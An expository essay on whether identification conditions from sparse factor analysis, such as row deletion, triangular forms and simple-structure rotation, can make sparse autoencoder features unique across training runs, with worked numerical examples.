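# Can identification constraints from sparse factor analysis make sparse autoencoder features unique?

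## Factor models, sparse autoencoders and what "unique" means

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many observed variables by a smaller number of unobserved ones, called factors. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, aiming to split those activations into parts that a person can interpret. Both methods approximate the data by a product of two unknown matrices, and in both, different pairs of matrices can fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians have found conditions that remove this ambiguity in factor analysis, many of which require a suitable pattern of zeros in one of the matrices. Whether similar conditions could make a sparse autoencoder's features unique depends on how alike the two models are.

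### The factor model

Suppose that students sit tests in six subjects, and that two abilities, one verbal and one mathematical, account for the way their scores rise and fall together. Write x for one student's scores, measured from the average, and f for that student's abilities. With d tests and r abilities, the factor model is

x = Λf + ε.

The matrix Λ has d rows and r columns. Its entries are the loadings: the number in row i and column j says how strongly test i depends on factor j. The vector ε holds whatever is peculiar to each test. In the version that Frühwirth-Schnatter, Hosszejni and Lopes (2023), in *When it counts*, call the basic factor model, the factors are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one, and the errors are Gaussian too, independent of the factors and of each other. The covariance matrix of the scores is then

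Ω = ΛΛᵀ + Σ₀,

where Σ₀ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. All correlation between tests comes from ΛΛᵀ. Nobody observes f, and a Gaussian distribution with mean zero has no structure beyond its covariance, so Ω is the only evidence there is about Λ.

*Factor Analysis*, a page from Florida State University's statistics department, has a worked example with six school subjects. The first two columns of numbers below are the example's loadings as the software first returns them, and the last two are the same loadings rotated by 45 degrees, with one axis flipped.

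| Subject | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 1, rotated | Factor 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaelic | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| English | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| History | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.82 | −0.08 |
| Arithmetic | 0.74 | −0.41 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Algebra | 0.74 | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Geometry | 0.68 | −0.36 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

The unrotated loadings suggest one general ability that helps in every subject, plus a leaning towards either the humanities or mathematics, while the rotated loadings suggest two fairly separate abilities. These are different theories of the mind, but they imply the same correlations. The factors contribute about 0.58 to the correlation between Gaelic and English under either set of loadings, and every other entry of ΛΛᵀ is also the same.

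### The sparse autoencoder

At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long vector of numbers, its activations. Reading these one coordinate at a time often fails. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They therefore wrote each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, where a direction need not coincide with any neuron:

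x ≈ Dz + b.

Here x is an activation vector with d entries. The dictionary D is a matrix whose m columns, called atoms, are directions in activation space. The code z lists how strongly each atom is active on this input, and most of its m entries are zero. The vector b is a constant offset. A feature is an atom together with its activations across inputs.

The encoder is the part that computes the code. In the standard design it is

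z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

where W and c are a matrix and a vector that the network learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder then computes the reconstruction x̂ = Dz + b. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values in the code. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty in favour of TopK, a function that keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. TopK lets the researcher choose the number of active features directly, and it avoids a side effect of the L1 penalty, which shrinks every activation towards zero. Standard training also holds each atom at length one. Without that rule one could double an atom, halve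 its activations and change nothing.

These dictionaries are overcomplete, meaning that m is greater than d, often by a wide margin. Bricken and colleagues learned 4,096 features from 512 neurons in the run they studied most closely, and 131,072 in their largest. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. The usual reason for such sizes is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold only d exactly perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed with small artificial networks that a network can use the extra directions with only modest interference, as long as few features are active at once. In one of its examples, five sparse features share two dimensions by pointing to the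 corners of a pentagon.

Researchers disagree about how much superposition occurs in real language models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the puzzling neurons that first motivated the idea. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

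### Where the zeros lie

If the columns of a matrix X are the inputs with the offset removed, factor analysis models them as X = ΛF + E and a sparse autoencoder approximates them as X ≈ DZ, so the two models have almost the same form. However, a factor model normally has fewer factors than variables, while a sparse autoencoder has more atoms than dimensions. The factor model also makes definite assumptions about the distribution of factors and noise, while the autoencoder is only trained to minimize a loss.

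Sparse factor analysis and sparse autoencoders also differ in what "sparse" refers to. Sparse factor analysis puts zeros in the loadings, so each variable depends on few factors. In an example from Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues, three of six measurements depend only on the first factor and the other three only on the second, so half the entries of Λ are zero. The factors themselves are dense, since every student has some amount of each ability. A sparse autoencoder puts zeros in the codes, so each input uses few features. For instance, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the small language model GPT-2 in which 64 of 16,384 features are active on any one input. The loss does not push the entries of D towards zero, and an atom will generally have some component along every coordinate of the activation space.

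### What uniqueness would buy

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in seed, the random number setting that fixes their starting weights. One run contained a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its automatically written description predicted well where it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to short strings of characters inside longer words, often in foreign-language text. A researcher who had trained only the first autoencoder might have reported that the language model has a feature for country names in court citations, when the finding described only one run. In the largest model Paulo and Belrose tested, only 30% of features had a counterpart in the other run.

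Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that if runs did agree, other groups could replicate a finding about a feature, researchers could carry labels over from one autoencoder to the next, and outsiders would have more reason to trust features learned from private data.

People disagree about how much is lost without uniqueness. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that if the aim is to uncover a network's true mechanism and two runs find different mechanisms, they cannot both be correct. That follows only if there is one true mechanism and each run is supposed to recover all of it. Paulo and Belrose conclude more mildly that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of what the model uses. Such a decomposition may be enough for steering a model or spotting a pattern in its activations,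 but the more ambitious hope of listing all of a model's features and checking from the list that the model will never lie presupposes that there is only one such list.

### Unique up to what?

Some differences between two fits do not matter, and a definition of uniqueness has to state which ones. It usually does this by naming a group of transformations to ignore. A representation is then unique up to that group if, for any two best fits g and g′, some transformation h in the group turns one into the other: g(x) = h(g′(x)) for every input x. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, also allow a small error ε, since exact equality can't be expected of real networks. They work with three groups, each contained in the one before it: all invertible linear maps, the rigid maps (rotations, reflections and shifts), and the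 signed permutations, which only reorder the axes and flip their signs. Uniqueness up to a smaller group is a stronger claim. Once ΛΛᵀ is fixed, the loadings of the six school subjects are unique up to rotation, but as the table showed, this does not determine what the factors are.

For autoencoders, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello require a signed permutation Π such that D is close to D′Πᵀ and z is close to Πz′ on almost every input. The condition covers the dictionary D and the codes z separately because two autoencoders can have matching dictionaries but different codes. ReLU activations cannot be negative, which rules out sign flips, so only the order of the atoms can differ.

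Definitions like these concern the best possible fit to unlimited data, but a trained autoencoder may not be close to that fit. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement they found to a loss function with many local optima. If they are right, two runs could disagree even when the best dictionary is unique. Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence of uniqueness than it looks, since a training procedure with a strong bias might reach the same poor solution every time.

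Nelson, Fumero and colleagues call a model statistically identifiable if retraining gives the same representation, and structurally identifiable if it gives a particular one that corresponds to something real in the process that generated the data. A method that recovers the truth on every run will agree across runs, but a method can also agree across runs and be wrong every time. This distinction is easy to overlook in factor analysis, because if the factor model is true and its loadings are identified, the fit that everyone converges on is the true one. But nobody knows whether a language model's activations arose from a sparse dictionary.

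On real activations, we can measure agreement between runs but not recovery of the true features, so it matters how closely agreement tracks recovery. Song and colleagues generated data from 16 known features in 8 dimensions and trained autoencoders with five seeds. Agreement between runs rose and fell with recovery of the known features, and the two measures ended at similar values. But the setup used information that isn't available for a language model. The autoencoders had exactly as many atoms as there were true features, and the TopK versions also used the true number of active features.

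### Four senses of "up to a known rotation"

Claims of uniqueness often include the qualification "up to a known rotation". This phrase covers at least four situations, which have very different consequences for interpreting individual features.

The mildest form of non-uniqueness is a signed permutation, which changes the order and signs of the features but leaves each one readable. If one autoencoder's feature 12 is another's feature 5,000, a matching algorithm can pair them without losing anything. It also doesn't matter whether a factor for an object's horizontal position increases from left to right or from right to left.

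A rotation can also be fixed by convention. In econometrics, the most popular rule makes the loading matrix lower triangular with a positive diagonal, so that the first variable depends only on the first factor, the second only on the first two, and so on. Everyone who follows the rule with the variables in the same order gets the same loadings, but the loadings depend on which variable comes first. In the school subjects example, history has a loading of 0.79 on the first factor if Gaelic is listed first, and 0.14 if arithmetic is. The factors are reproducible, but interpreting them as real abilities requires some reason to think that the subject listed first depends on only one ability.

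In a third case, the rotation lies between two spaces, such as the activations of two separately trained networks. The residual stream, the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer, has no special axes. As Elhage and colleagues note for word embeddings, one can transform the vectors and undo the transformation in the weights that read them without changing the model's outputs. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues prove that if two networks compute the same outputs, and their later layers roughly preserve distances, their inner representations nearly agree up to a rigid map. One can estimate such a map by running both networks on the same inputs and finding the orthogonal matrix Q that best maps one set of activations onto the other. An atom a in the first space then corresponds to Qa in the second. This translates features already found but doesn't help find them, because Q maps every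 direction equally well, whether or not it is meaningful.

Finally, we may know the subspace but not the axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that fail to reappear across seeds lie in a subspace that does reappear. We can therefore measure how much of an activation falls in that subspace, because the length of a projection does not depend on the choice of axes. But a label on any single atom there describes an axis specific to one training run. In the example of the six school subjects, ΛΛᵀ likewise determines the plane spanned by the two columns of loadings, but not the angle of the axes within it.

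## Why loadings can be rotated, and the classical conditions that prevent it

### The same covariances from different factors

An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix P with PPᵀ = I. Multiplying by PPᵀ changes nothing, so one can insert it into the middle of the factor model:

x = Λf + ε = (ΛP)(Pᵀf) + ε.

The right-hand side is again a factor model, with loadings ΛP and factors Pᵀf. The new factors meet every assumption that the old ones met. Their covariance matrix is PᵀIP = I, so they have variance one and are uncorrelated, and because they are Gaussian, that also makes them independent. The noise has not changed at all. The covariance matrix of the data is

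(ΛP)(ΛP)ᵀ + Σ₀ = ΛPPᵀΛᵀ + Σ₀ = ΛΛᵀ + Σ₀,

the same as before, and so no amount of data can tell Λ from ΛP. The argument needs Gaussian factors at one point only: rotated versions of independent non-Gaussian factors are generally not independent, which offers another way to fix the rotation. Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, also consider factors that may correlate with each other. There the ambiguity is larger, since any invertible matrix can take the place of P.

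The six-variable example from Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues, in which each factor has three variables of its own, makes the effect easy to see. Rotating by an angle α turns a row (λ, 0) into (λ cos α, λ sin α) and a row (0, λ) into (−λ sin α, λ cos α). With some illustrative numbers and an angle of 30 degrees, the loadings become:

| Variable | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 1, rotated | Factor 2, rotated |
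|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.45 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.30 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.43 |

Variables 1 and 2 have covariance 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 on the left, and 0.69 × 0.61 + 0.40 × 0.35 gives the same on the right. Variables 1 and 4 are uncorrelated in both versions, but on the right this is because two products cancel. Rotating by any angle other than a multiple of 90 degrees makes all six zeros nonzero. Rotating by a multiple of 90 degrees gives one of the eight signed permutations of the original. The covariance matrix is therefore compatible with a very sparse loading matrix and with infinitely many that have no zeros.

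As with the school subjects, rotation does not change the subspace spanned by the columns of Λ. There may be good reasons to prefer one set of axes in that subspace, but *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015) points out that if the model requires only uncorrelated factors, those reasons must come from outside the observed variables.

### Separating shared variance from noise

Reiersøl (1950), in *On the Identifiability of Parameters in Thurstone's Multiple Factor Analysis*, took a definition from econometrics: a parameter is identifiable if the joint distribution of the observed variables determines it uniquely. Anderson and Rubin then split the problem into two steps. The first, variance identification, is to establish whether Ω determines the noise variances Σ₀ and hence the shared covariance ΛΛᵀ. The second is to establish whether ΛΛᵀ determines Λ. They also proved that two loading matrices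 of the same size and full rank with the same ΛΛᵀ differ only by a rotation, so rotation is the only ambiguity left once the first step succeeds.

Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues complain that much of the literature takes the first step, separating noise variance from shared variance, for granted. This is difficult because the noise variances appear only on the diagonal of Ω, where each is added to the shared variance of the same variable. If a test has variance one, we can't tell from that number how much of it is noise. We have to work out the shared part from the covariances between different variables.

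For the first three variables of the example this works. Write ωᵢⱼ for the covariance of variables i and j. Then ω₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, ω₁₃ = λ₁λ₃ and ω₂₃ = λ₂λ₃, and therefore

λ₁² = ω₁₂ω₁₃ / ω₂₃.

With the numbers in the table, this is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is 0.8². If the variable has variance one, its noise variance is 0.36.

If we drop the sixth variable, the second factor affects only variables 4 and 5, and the only covariance that carries information about it is ω₄₅ = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Loadings of 0.75 and 0.72 have the same product, as do infinitely many other pairs, and for each pair we can choose noise variances that match the diagonal of Ω. We therefore can't tell which of the two variables measures the factor better. Fixing the rotation would not help, because ΛΛᵀ itself is not uniquely determined.

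Anderson and Rubin proved that, with a single factor, three nonzero loadings are necessary and sufficient to determine the noise variances. With several factors, each column needs at least three nonzero loadings, and this must remain true after every invertible change of the factors. Even then, the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Rotating the five-variable example by 30 degrees gives both columns five nonzero loadings, so they meet the minimum, but the covariance matrix is unchanged and the noise variances are still undetermined.

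Their sufficient condition, the row-deletion condition, avoids this trap. Delete any one row of Λ. If the remaining rows always contain two separate sets of r rows, each of rank r, then Ω determines Σ₀ and ΛΛᵀ. To see why, let i be the variable whose row was deleted, let A and B be the two sets of variables, and write Ω(A,B) for the block of covariances between them. That block equals Λ_AΛ_Bᵀ, which is invertible, and since A and B do not overlap it contains no noise variances. The shared variance of variable i is then

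λᵢλᵢᵀ = Ω(i,B) Ω(A,B)⁻¹ Ω(A,i),

where λᵢ is row i of Λ. Everything on the right is a covariance between different variables. Any other solution with r factors has to satisfy the same equation, so it has the same shared variances, and subtracting these from the diagonal of Ω gives the noise variances. With one factor, the formula reduces to the ratio of three covariances above.

The six-variable example satisfies the condition. If row 1 is deleted, rows 2 and 4 form one set of rank two and rows 3 and 5 form another, and deleting any other row also leaves two such sets. The five-variable example fails because deleting row 4 leaves row 5 as the only row that loads on the second factor, and each of the two separate sets would need a row that does.

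The condition needs two sets of r rows plus the deleted row, so it requires d ≥ 2r + 1. Identification is sometimes possible with fewer variables. Anderson and Rubin showed that their condition is necessary with one or two factors, but they cite an example by Wilson and Worcester with six variables and three factors that has exactly one solution, although row deletion would require seven variables.

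### How many factors the covariances can support

A cruder approach is to count equations and unknowns. Ω is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, and each gives one equation. The unknowns are d noise variances and dr loadings, but some of the loadings are redundant because of rotation. An r × r orthogonal matrix has r² entries, which must satisfy r(r + 1)/2 equations for its rows to have length one and be perpendicular to each other. That leaves r(r − 1)/2 free parameters, which is one angle when r = 2 and three when r = 3. The number of equations minus the number of genuine unknowns is

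d(d + 1)/2 − d − dr + r(r − 1)/2 = ½[(d − r)² − (d + r)].

Setting this to at least zero and solving for r gives the Ledermann bound:

r ≤ ½(2d + 1 − √(8d + 1)).

| Observed variables | Most factors that can satisfy row deletion | Most factors within the Ledermann bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 15 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 | 49 | 86 |

For large d, the Ledermann bound allows almost as many factors as variables, while row deletion allows about half as many. But counting equations and unknowns does not prove identifiability. Anderson and Rubin warn that the equations may not be independent and that their solution may involve complex numbers or negative variances. Decades later, Shapiro's *Identifiability of factor analysis* (1985) gave a simple counting rule for generic local identifiability. "Local" means that no other solution lies close by, and "generic" means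 that this holds with probability one for loadings drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Shapiro conjectured that the same threshold also rules out distant solutions, and *Multi-Channel Factor Analysis* (2024) credits Bekker and ten Berge with the proof.

Sparse loadings are not generic, because they contain exact zeros, which a random draw from a continuous distribution would never produce. The five-variable example has such zeros, and it is not identified even though its two factors are within the bound of 2.3. *Cover It Up! Bipartite Graphs Uncover Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2022) therefore applies the Ledermann bound only to dense loadings. With structural zeros, one has to examine the pattern of zeros, for instance by counting the nonzero rows in every group of columns. *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) also notes that a model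 with more factors than the bound allows is not necessarily unidentified.

All of this assumes that r is known. Reiersøl proved that if r factors reproduce Ω, so do infinitely many solutions with more than r. Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which variable 2 has noise variance 0.51. Adding a third factor that affects only this variable, with loading 0.5, and reducing the variable's noise variance by 0.25 to 0.26 leaves Ω unchanged, because the new factor is just relabeled noise. This spurious factor is easy to spot because it has only one nonzero loading. But rotating it together with the first factor produces two columns that both look like real factors.

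### Fixing the rotation

When ΛΛᵀ is known, Λ is still ambiguous up to a rotation. A rotation has r(r − 1)/2 free parameters, so identifying Λ requires at least that many restrictions. With two factors, one well-placed zero is enough to determine Λ up to signs. The example has six zeros, far more than the minimum.

The positive lower triangular rule, popular in econometrics, requires Λ to have zeros above the diagonal and positive numbers on it, which imposes exactly the minimum number of zeros. Anderson and Rubin describe the rule geometrically, treating each row of Λ as a vector in the space of factors. The first variable's row defines the first axis, the second variable's row lies in the plane of the first two axes, and so on. The first r variables alone therefore determine the rotation of the axes.

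The positive lower triangular rule breaks down when the first r rows do not point in r different directions, as in the six-variable example. Variables 1 and 2 both depend only on the first factor. The top right corner is zero only if the first axis runs along row 1. But row 2 runs along the same axis, so its second loading is also zero, and the rule requires it to be positive. No rotation of these loadings satisfies the rule. If a researcher imposes it anyway, the model cannot reproduce the true Ω, and the estimated covariances may be biased. Listing variable 4 second would solve the problem, but a researcher who does not yet know the factors cannot know to do this.

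Allowing zeros on the diagonal can bring the ambiguity back, so it is not a satisfactory fix. For example, if there are three factors and the first three variables depend only on the first, any rotation of the other two factors preserves those variables' zeros.

Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues instead use a less strict triangular form. The leading loading of a column is its first nonzero loading. In their ordered generalized lower triangular form, the leading loadings are positive, and each lies further down than the one in the previous column. The six-variable example already has this form, with leading loadings in rows 1 and 4. They prove that two matrices of this form with the same ΛΛᵀ are identical, even if the rows of the leading loadings aren't known in advance. They also prove that any loading matrix of full rank can be rotated into this form in exactly one way.

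The rotation is straightforward to compute from the r rows of the loading matrix that are not linear combinations of the rows above them. The first of these rows gives the first axis, and the part of each later one that is perpendicular to the earlier axes gives the next axis. In the rotated table above, row 1 is (0.69, 0.40). Rows 2 and 3 are multiples of it, so the next row selected is row 4, (−0.45, 0.78). These two rows are perpendicular, and using them as axes recovers the original table with all its zeros.

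In estimated loadings, row 2 will almost never be an exact multiple of row 1 because of sampling error, so the procedure would pick the first r rows and produce an ordinary triangular matrix. The generalized form therefore has to be imposed during estimation. Frühwirth-Schnatter, Hosszejni and Lopes (2023), in *Sparse Bayesian factor analysis when the number of factors is unknown*, do this with a prior that gives each loading some probability of being exactly zero. They require only that the leading loadings lie in different rows, which fixes Λ up to a signed permutation, and sort the columns afterwards. The same requirement helps identify superfluous factors. If the true loadings satisfy a stronger version of the row-deletion condition, in which more rows are deleted, every superfluous factor appears as a column with a single nonzero loading, and one can move it into the noise term.

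### Unique by convention

The generalized triangular form can represent every covariance matrix that a factor model can produce, but the unique loading matrix it selects may not be the true Λ. Suppose we add a seventh variable to the example that depends equally on both factors, with loadings (0.5, 0.5). If it comes last, the procedure returns the true loadings. If it comes first, the first axis has to point along its row of loadings, halfway between the two true factors. Variable 1 then has loadings of 0.57 and 0.57 instead of 0.8 and 0, variable 4 has 0.64 and −0.64, and all six variables that depend on only one factor appear to depend on both. Collecting more data would make a researcher more confident in these loadings without correcting them.

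Anderson and Rubin call the triangular rule and several similar ones "more or less arbitrary ways of determining the factor loadings uniquely", with no basis in psychological theory. Such a rule picks one solution from a class of equivalent ones, mainly to simplify the mathematics.

Another rule on their list makes ΛᵀΛ diagonal, with its entries in descending order. The columns of Λ are then perpendicular, and the first factor accounts for as much of the shared variance as possible. The unrotated loadings of the six school subjects appear to follow this rule, since the products of each subject's two loadings sum to almost exactly zero. Those loadings suggested one general ability that helps in every subject. But *Factor Models in Statistics* points out that if every variable is positively correlated with every other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem of linear algebra guarantees that the first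 factor has positive loadings throughout under this rule. The six positive loadings therefore add no evidence for a general ability beyond the positive correlations themselves, though such an ability may exist.

Zeros can be more meaningful restrictions because they can come from knowledge of the tests. For example, a psychologist may know that a mental arithmetic test does not require some verbal skill, and so set that loading to zero. When the factors are allowed to correlate, Anderson and Rubin's conditions for identifying a column up to scale are that it has at least r − 1 such zeros and that the rows containing them have rank r − 1.

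Reiersøl studied the harder case in which nobody specifies the positions of the zeros. If each variable is again treated as a vector in the space of factors, the variables that do not depend on a given factor lie in a subspace of one dimension less, which is a line through the origin when r = 2 and a plane through the origin when r = 3. As Anderson and Rubin report the result, Reiersøl assumed that each column has at least r zeros, and that each of these subspaces contains enough variables to span it even after any one of them is removed. Provided that ΛΛᵀ is identified, the loadings are then identified if and only if no other subspace has the same property. In the example, variables 1 to 3 lie on one line and variables 4 to 6 on another. The seventh variable is alone on a third line, so the condition holds. Adding an eighth variable with loadings (0.3, 0.3) would put two variables on the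 third line, which would then have the same property as the other two, and the condition would fail.

*Factor Models in Statistics* objects to confirmatory factor analysis, the practice of fixing some loadings at zero and testing whether the model still fits, on grounds that apply to all arguments from zeros. Any loading matrix with the required zeros has infinitely many rotations without them, and all of these fit exactly as well. The test checks only whether ΛΛᵀ has the special form that makes the zeros possible. I think this is right about the test, but it would be odd to ignore the special form when it occurs. Most covariance matrices have no rotation with six zeros in twelve loadings, so finding one calls for some explanation, and an obvious candidate is that two separate causes are at work. This inference depends on a judgment about which explanations are plausible, which the likelihood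 does not measure.

### Factor values remain uncertain even when the loadings are known

Even if we know r, Λ and Σ₀ exactly, we cannot uniquely determine the factors themselves, such as one student's verbal ability. Each student supplies only d scores, while the model has r factors and d noise terms. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) traces this problem to Wilson's review of a 1927 book by Charles Spearman, the psychologist who had introduced general intelligence as a factor. Wilson observed that more than one constructed variable could serve as that factor.

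The best linear estimate of the factors is

f̂ = Λᵀ(ΛΛᵀ + Σ₀)⁻¹x.

The error of this estimate has covariance matrix C = (I + ΛᵀΣ₀⁻¹Λ)⁻¹, which is nonzero as long as every variable contains some noise. So f̂ varies less than the factors should and does not strictly satisfy the model. We can correct this by adding a random vector u with covariance C, drawn independently of x. Both f̂ + u and f̂ − u have variance one in each coordinate and fit the model exactly, with x − Λ(f̂ + u) and x − Λ(f̂ − u) as the respective noise terms.

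Two such versions of a factor can have a correlation as low as 2ρ² − 1, where ρ is the correlation between the factor and its best estimate. Peeters traces this quantity to Guttman. If ρ² is 0.5, the estimate has a correlation of about 0.71 with the factor, which many researchers would be happy with, but two versions of that factor can be uncorrelated. For the first factor in the six-variable example, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, ρ² is about 0.77 and the lowest correlation between two versions is 0.53.

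Psychometricians have disagreed sharply about what this means. Bartholomew argued that it is ordinary statistical uncertainty, because the factor is a random variable, and that we should report the distribution the data give us for it. Peeters agreed that the uncertainty should be reported but denied that this removes the problem, since the loadings are still compatible with very different positions on the factor for the same people. Bartholomew's answer seems sufficient for estimating a student's ability with a margin of error, but it is less satisfying if the aim is to find out what the factor is. The part u is unrelated to all the observed tests but could be strongly related to something outside them, such as family income. Two versions of the factor could therefore have identical loadings but quite different relations to variables outside the tests.

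The problem shrinks as the number of variables grows. With a single factor, or with factors that share no variables, the uncertainty about a factor is 1/(1 + s), where s is the sum of λ²/σ² over its variables and σ² is the noise variance. Ten copies of the three tests above, each with its own independent noise, would raise the lowest correlation between versions from 0.53 to 0.94, and a hundred copies would raise it to 0.99. Peeters proves more generally that f̂ converges to the true factors, whether or not they are Gaussian, as variables are added and the number of factors stays fixed. This requires each factor to affect a fixed share of the variables, and its nonzero loadings, relative to the noise, to stay away from zero. With finitely many variables that all have noise, f̂ does not recover the factors exactly, but a noiseless variable that depends on a single factor reveals that factor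 exactly. Krijnen, Dijkstra and Gill (1998), in *Conditions for factor (in)determinacy in factor analysis*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for observing the factors through a finite number of variables.

Every variable that depends on a factor, however weakly, adds a term to s. Sparse methods that force small loadings to zero discard those terms. Peeters therefore prefers to estimate dense loadings first and then rotate them towards a simple pattern, which leaves many loadings small but few exactly zero.

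Adding variables does not fix the rotation, however, so Peeters has to settle it by a separate assumption. If f̂ converges to f, then for any orthogonal matrix P the rotated estimate Pᵀf̂ converges to Pᵀf. With enough tests, we could learn exactly where each student stands relative to the others in the space of abilities and still not know which directions in that space are the abilities. If the factors are Gaussian, the cloud of students is round, so we can't pick out those directions from its shape either.

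## How zeros in the loadings select one rotation

The tests may show where the axes belong even when the distribution of abilities does not. Each row of Λ is a point in the space of abilities, and a test that requires only one ability lies on that ability's axis. In the 1930s the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone therefore proposed choosing the rotation that gives the loadings as many zeros as possible. He called such loadings a simple structure.

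### Thurstone's criteria

Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, quote the passage of Thurstone's 1947 book that deals with uniqueness. Thurstone complained there that so plausible an idea had met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians", but admitted that the necessary and sufficient conditions for a unique simple structure still needed investigation. In their place the book offers five criteria that "probably constitute sufficient conditions":

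1. Every variable has a zero loading on at least one factor.
2. For every factor, r linearly independent rows have a zero loading on it.
3. For every pair of factors, several variables load on one but not on the other.
4. For every pair of factors, a large proportion of variables load on neither. This applies when there are four or more factors.
5. For every pair of factors, only a few variables load on both.

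The second criterion contains a mistake. It requires r linearly independent rows with a zero in the same column, but such rows span at most r − 1 dimensions.

Thurstone put more trust in plots, rotating by hand and judging the results by eye. If we plot each variable as a point, with its loadings on two factors as coordinates, a convincing simple structure has two streaks of points from the origin along the axes, with many points near the origin and few elsewhere. If the points fill a disc evenly, no choice of axes is convincing.

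### Rotating to the sparsest loadings

We first estimate any loading matrix that fits the data and then search its rotations for the sparsest one. The search can minimize the sum of the absolute values of the loadings, called the L1 loss. Counting zeros does not work, because estimated loadings are almost never exactly zero. *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems* (Liu, Wallin and colleagues, 2022) also studies the Lᵖ losses, which add up |λ|ᵖ for some p between 0 and 1. As p approaches 0, the Lᵖ loss approaches the number of nonzero loadings.

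Varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958 and which is still the most popular rotation method, maximizes the variance of the squared loadings within each column, summed over the columns:

Σₖ [ (1/d) Σᵢ λᵢₖ⁴ − ((1/d) Σᵢ λᵢₖ²)² ].

The variance that varimax maximizes is large when a column has some large loadings and many small ones. Varimax therefore favors sparse loadings, as the L1 loss does, but its objective is smooth. One can also justify it as a way to detect heavy-tailed factors.

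Suppose three variables have the row (1, 0) and three have (0, 1). Rotating by an angle α gives every row entries of size |cos α| and |sin α|, so the L1 loss is 6(|cos α| + |sin α|). The square of the sum in parentheses is 1 + |sin 2α|, which is smallest when α is a multiple of 90 degrees. The minimizers are therefore exactly the signed permutations of the original loadings. The next table compares this loss with the others. For varimax, it shows only the sum of fourth powers because the other term does not change with α here.

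| Angle | Nonzero loadings | L1 loss | Lᵖ loss, p = 0.5 | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 5° | 12 | 6.50 | 7.76 | 5.91 |
| 15° | 12 | 7.35 | 8.95 | 5.25 |
| 30° | 12 | 8.20 | 9.83 | 3.75 |
| 45° | 12 | 8.49 | 10.09 | 3.00 |

All of these criteria select the right rotation, but they differ in how heavily they penalize a small error. Rotating 5 degrees away from it raises the L1 loss by 8% and the Lᵖ loss by 29%, but lowers the varimax sum by only 1.5%.

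Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If every variable loads on at most one factor, which they call a perfect simple structure, and Λ has full rank, then Λ minimizes the Lᵖ loss for every p up to and including 1, and the only other minimizers are its signed permutations. They also relate rotation to penalized estimation, which adds the sparsity loss to the fitting objective. The penalty usually makes the loadings sparser but worsens the fit. As its weight shrinks to zero, the penalized solution approaches the rotated one under mild conditions, so in the limit the penalty only selects among solutions that fit equally well.

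### When two rotations are equally sparse

Some loading matrices have more than one sparsest rotation. The two right-hand columns below are the two left-hand columns rotated by 45 degrees.

| Variable | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 1, rotated | Factor 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 | 0 |

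Before the rotation, variables 1 and 2 each load on one factor, and variables 3 and 4 load on both. After it, the reverse is true. Both versions have two zeros and the same collection of absolute values, so they have the same L1 loss, 4.83, and they also tie on every other loss that sums a function of |λ| over the loadings. Adding more variables of the same kinds would not break the tie, even with three copies of each row, when the row-deletion condition holds and ΛΛᵀ is identified.

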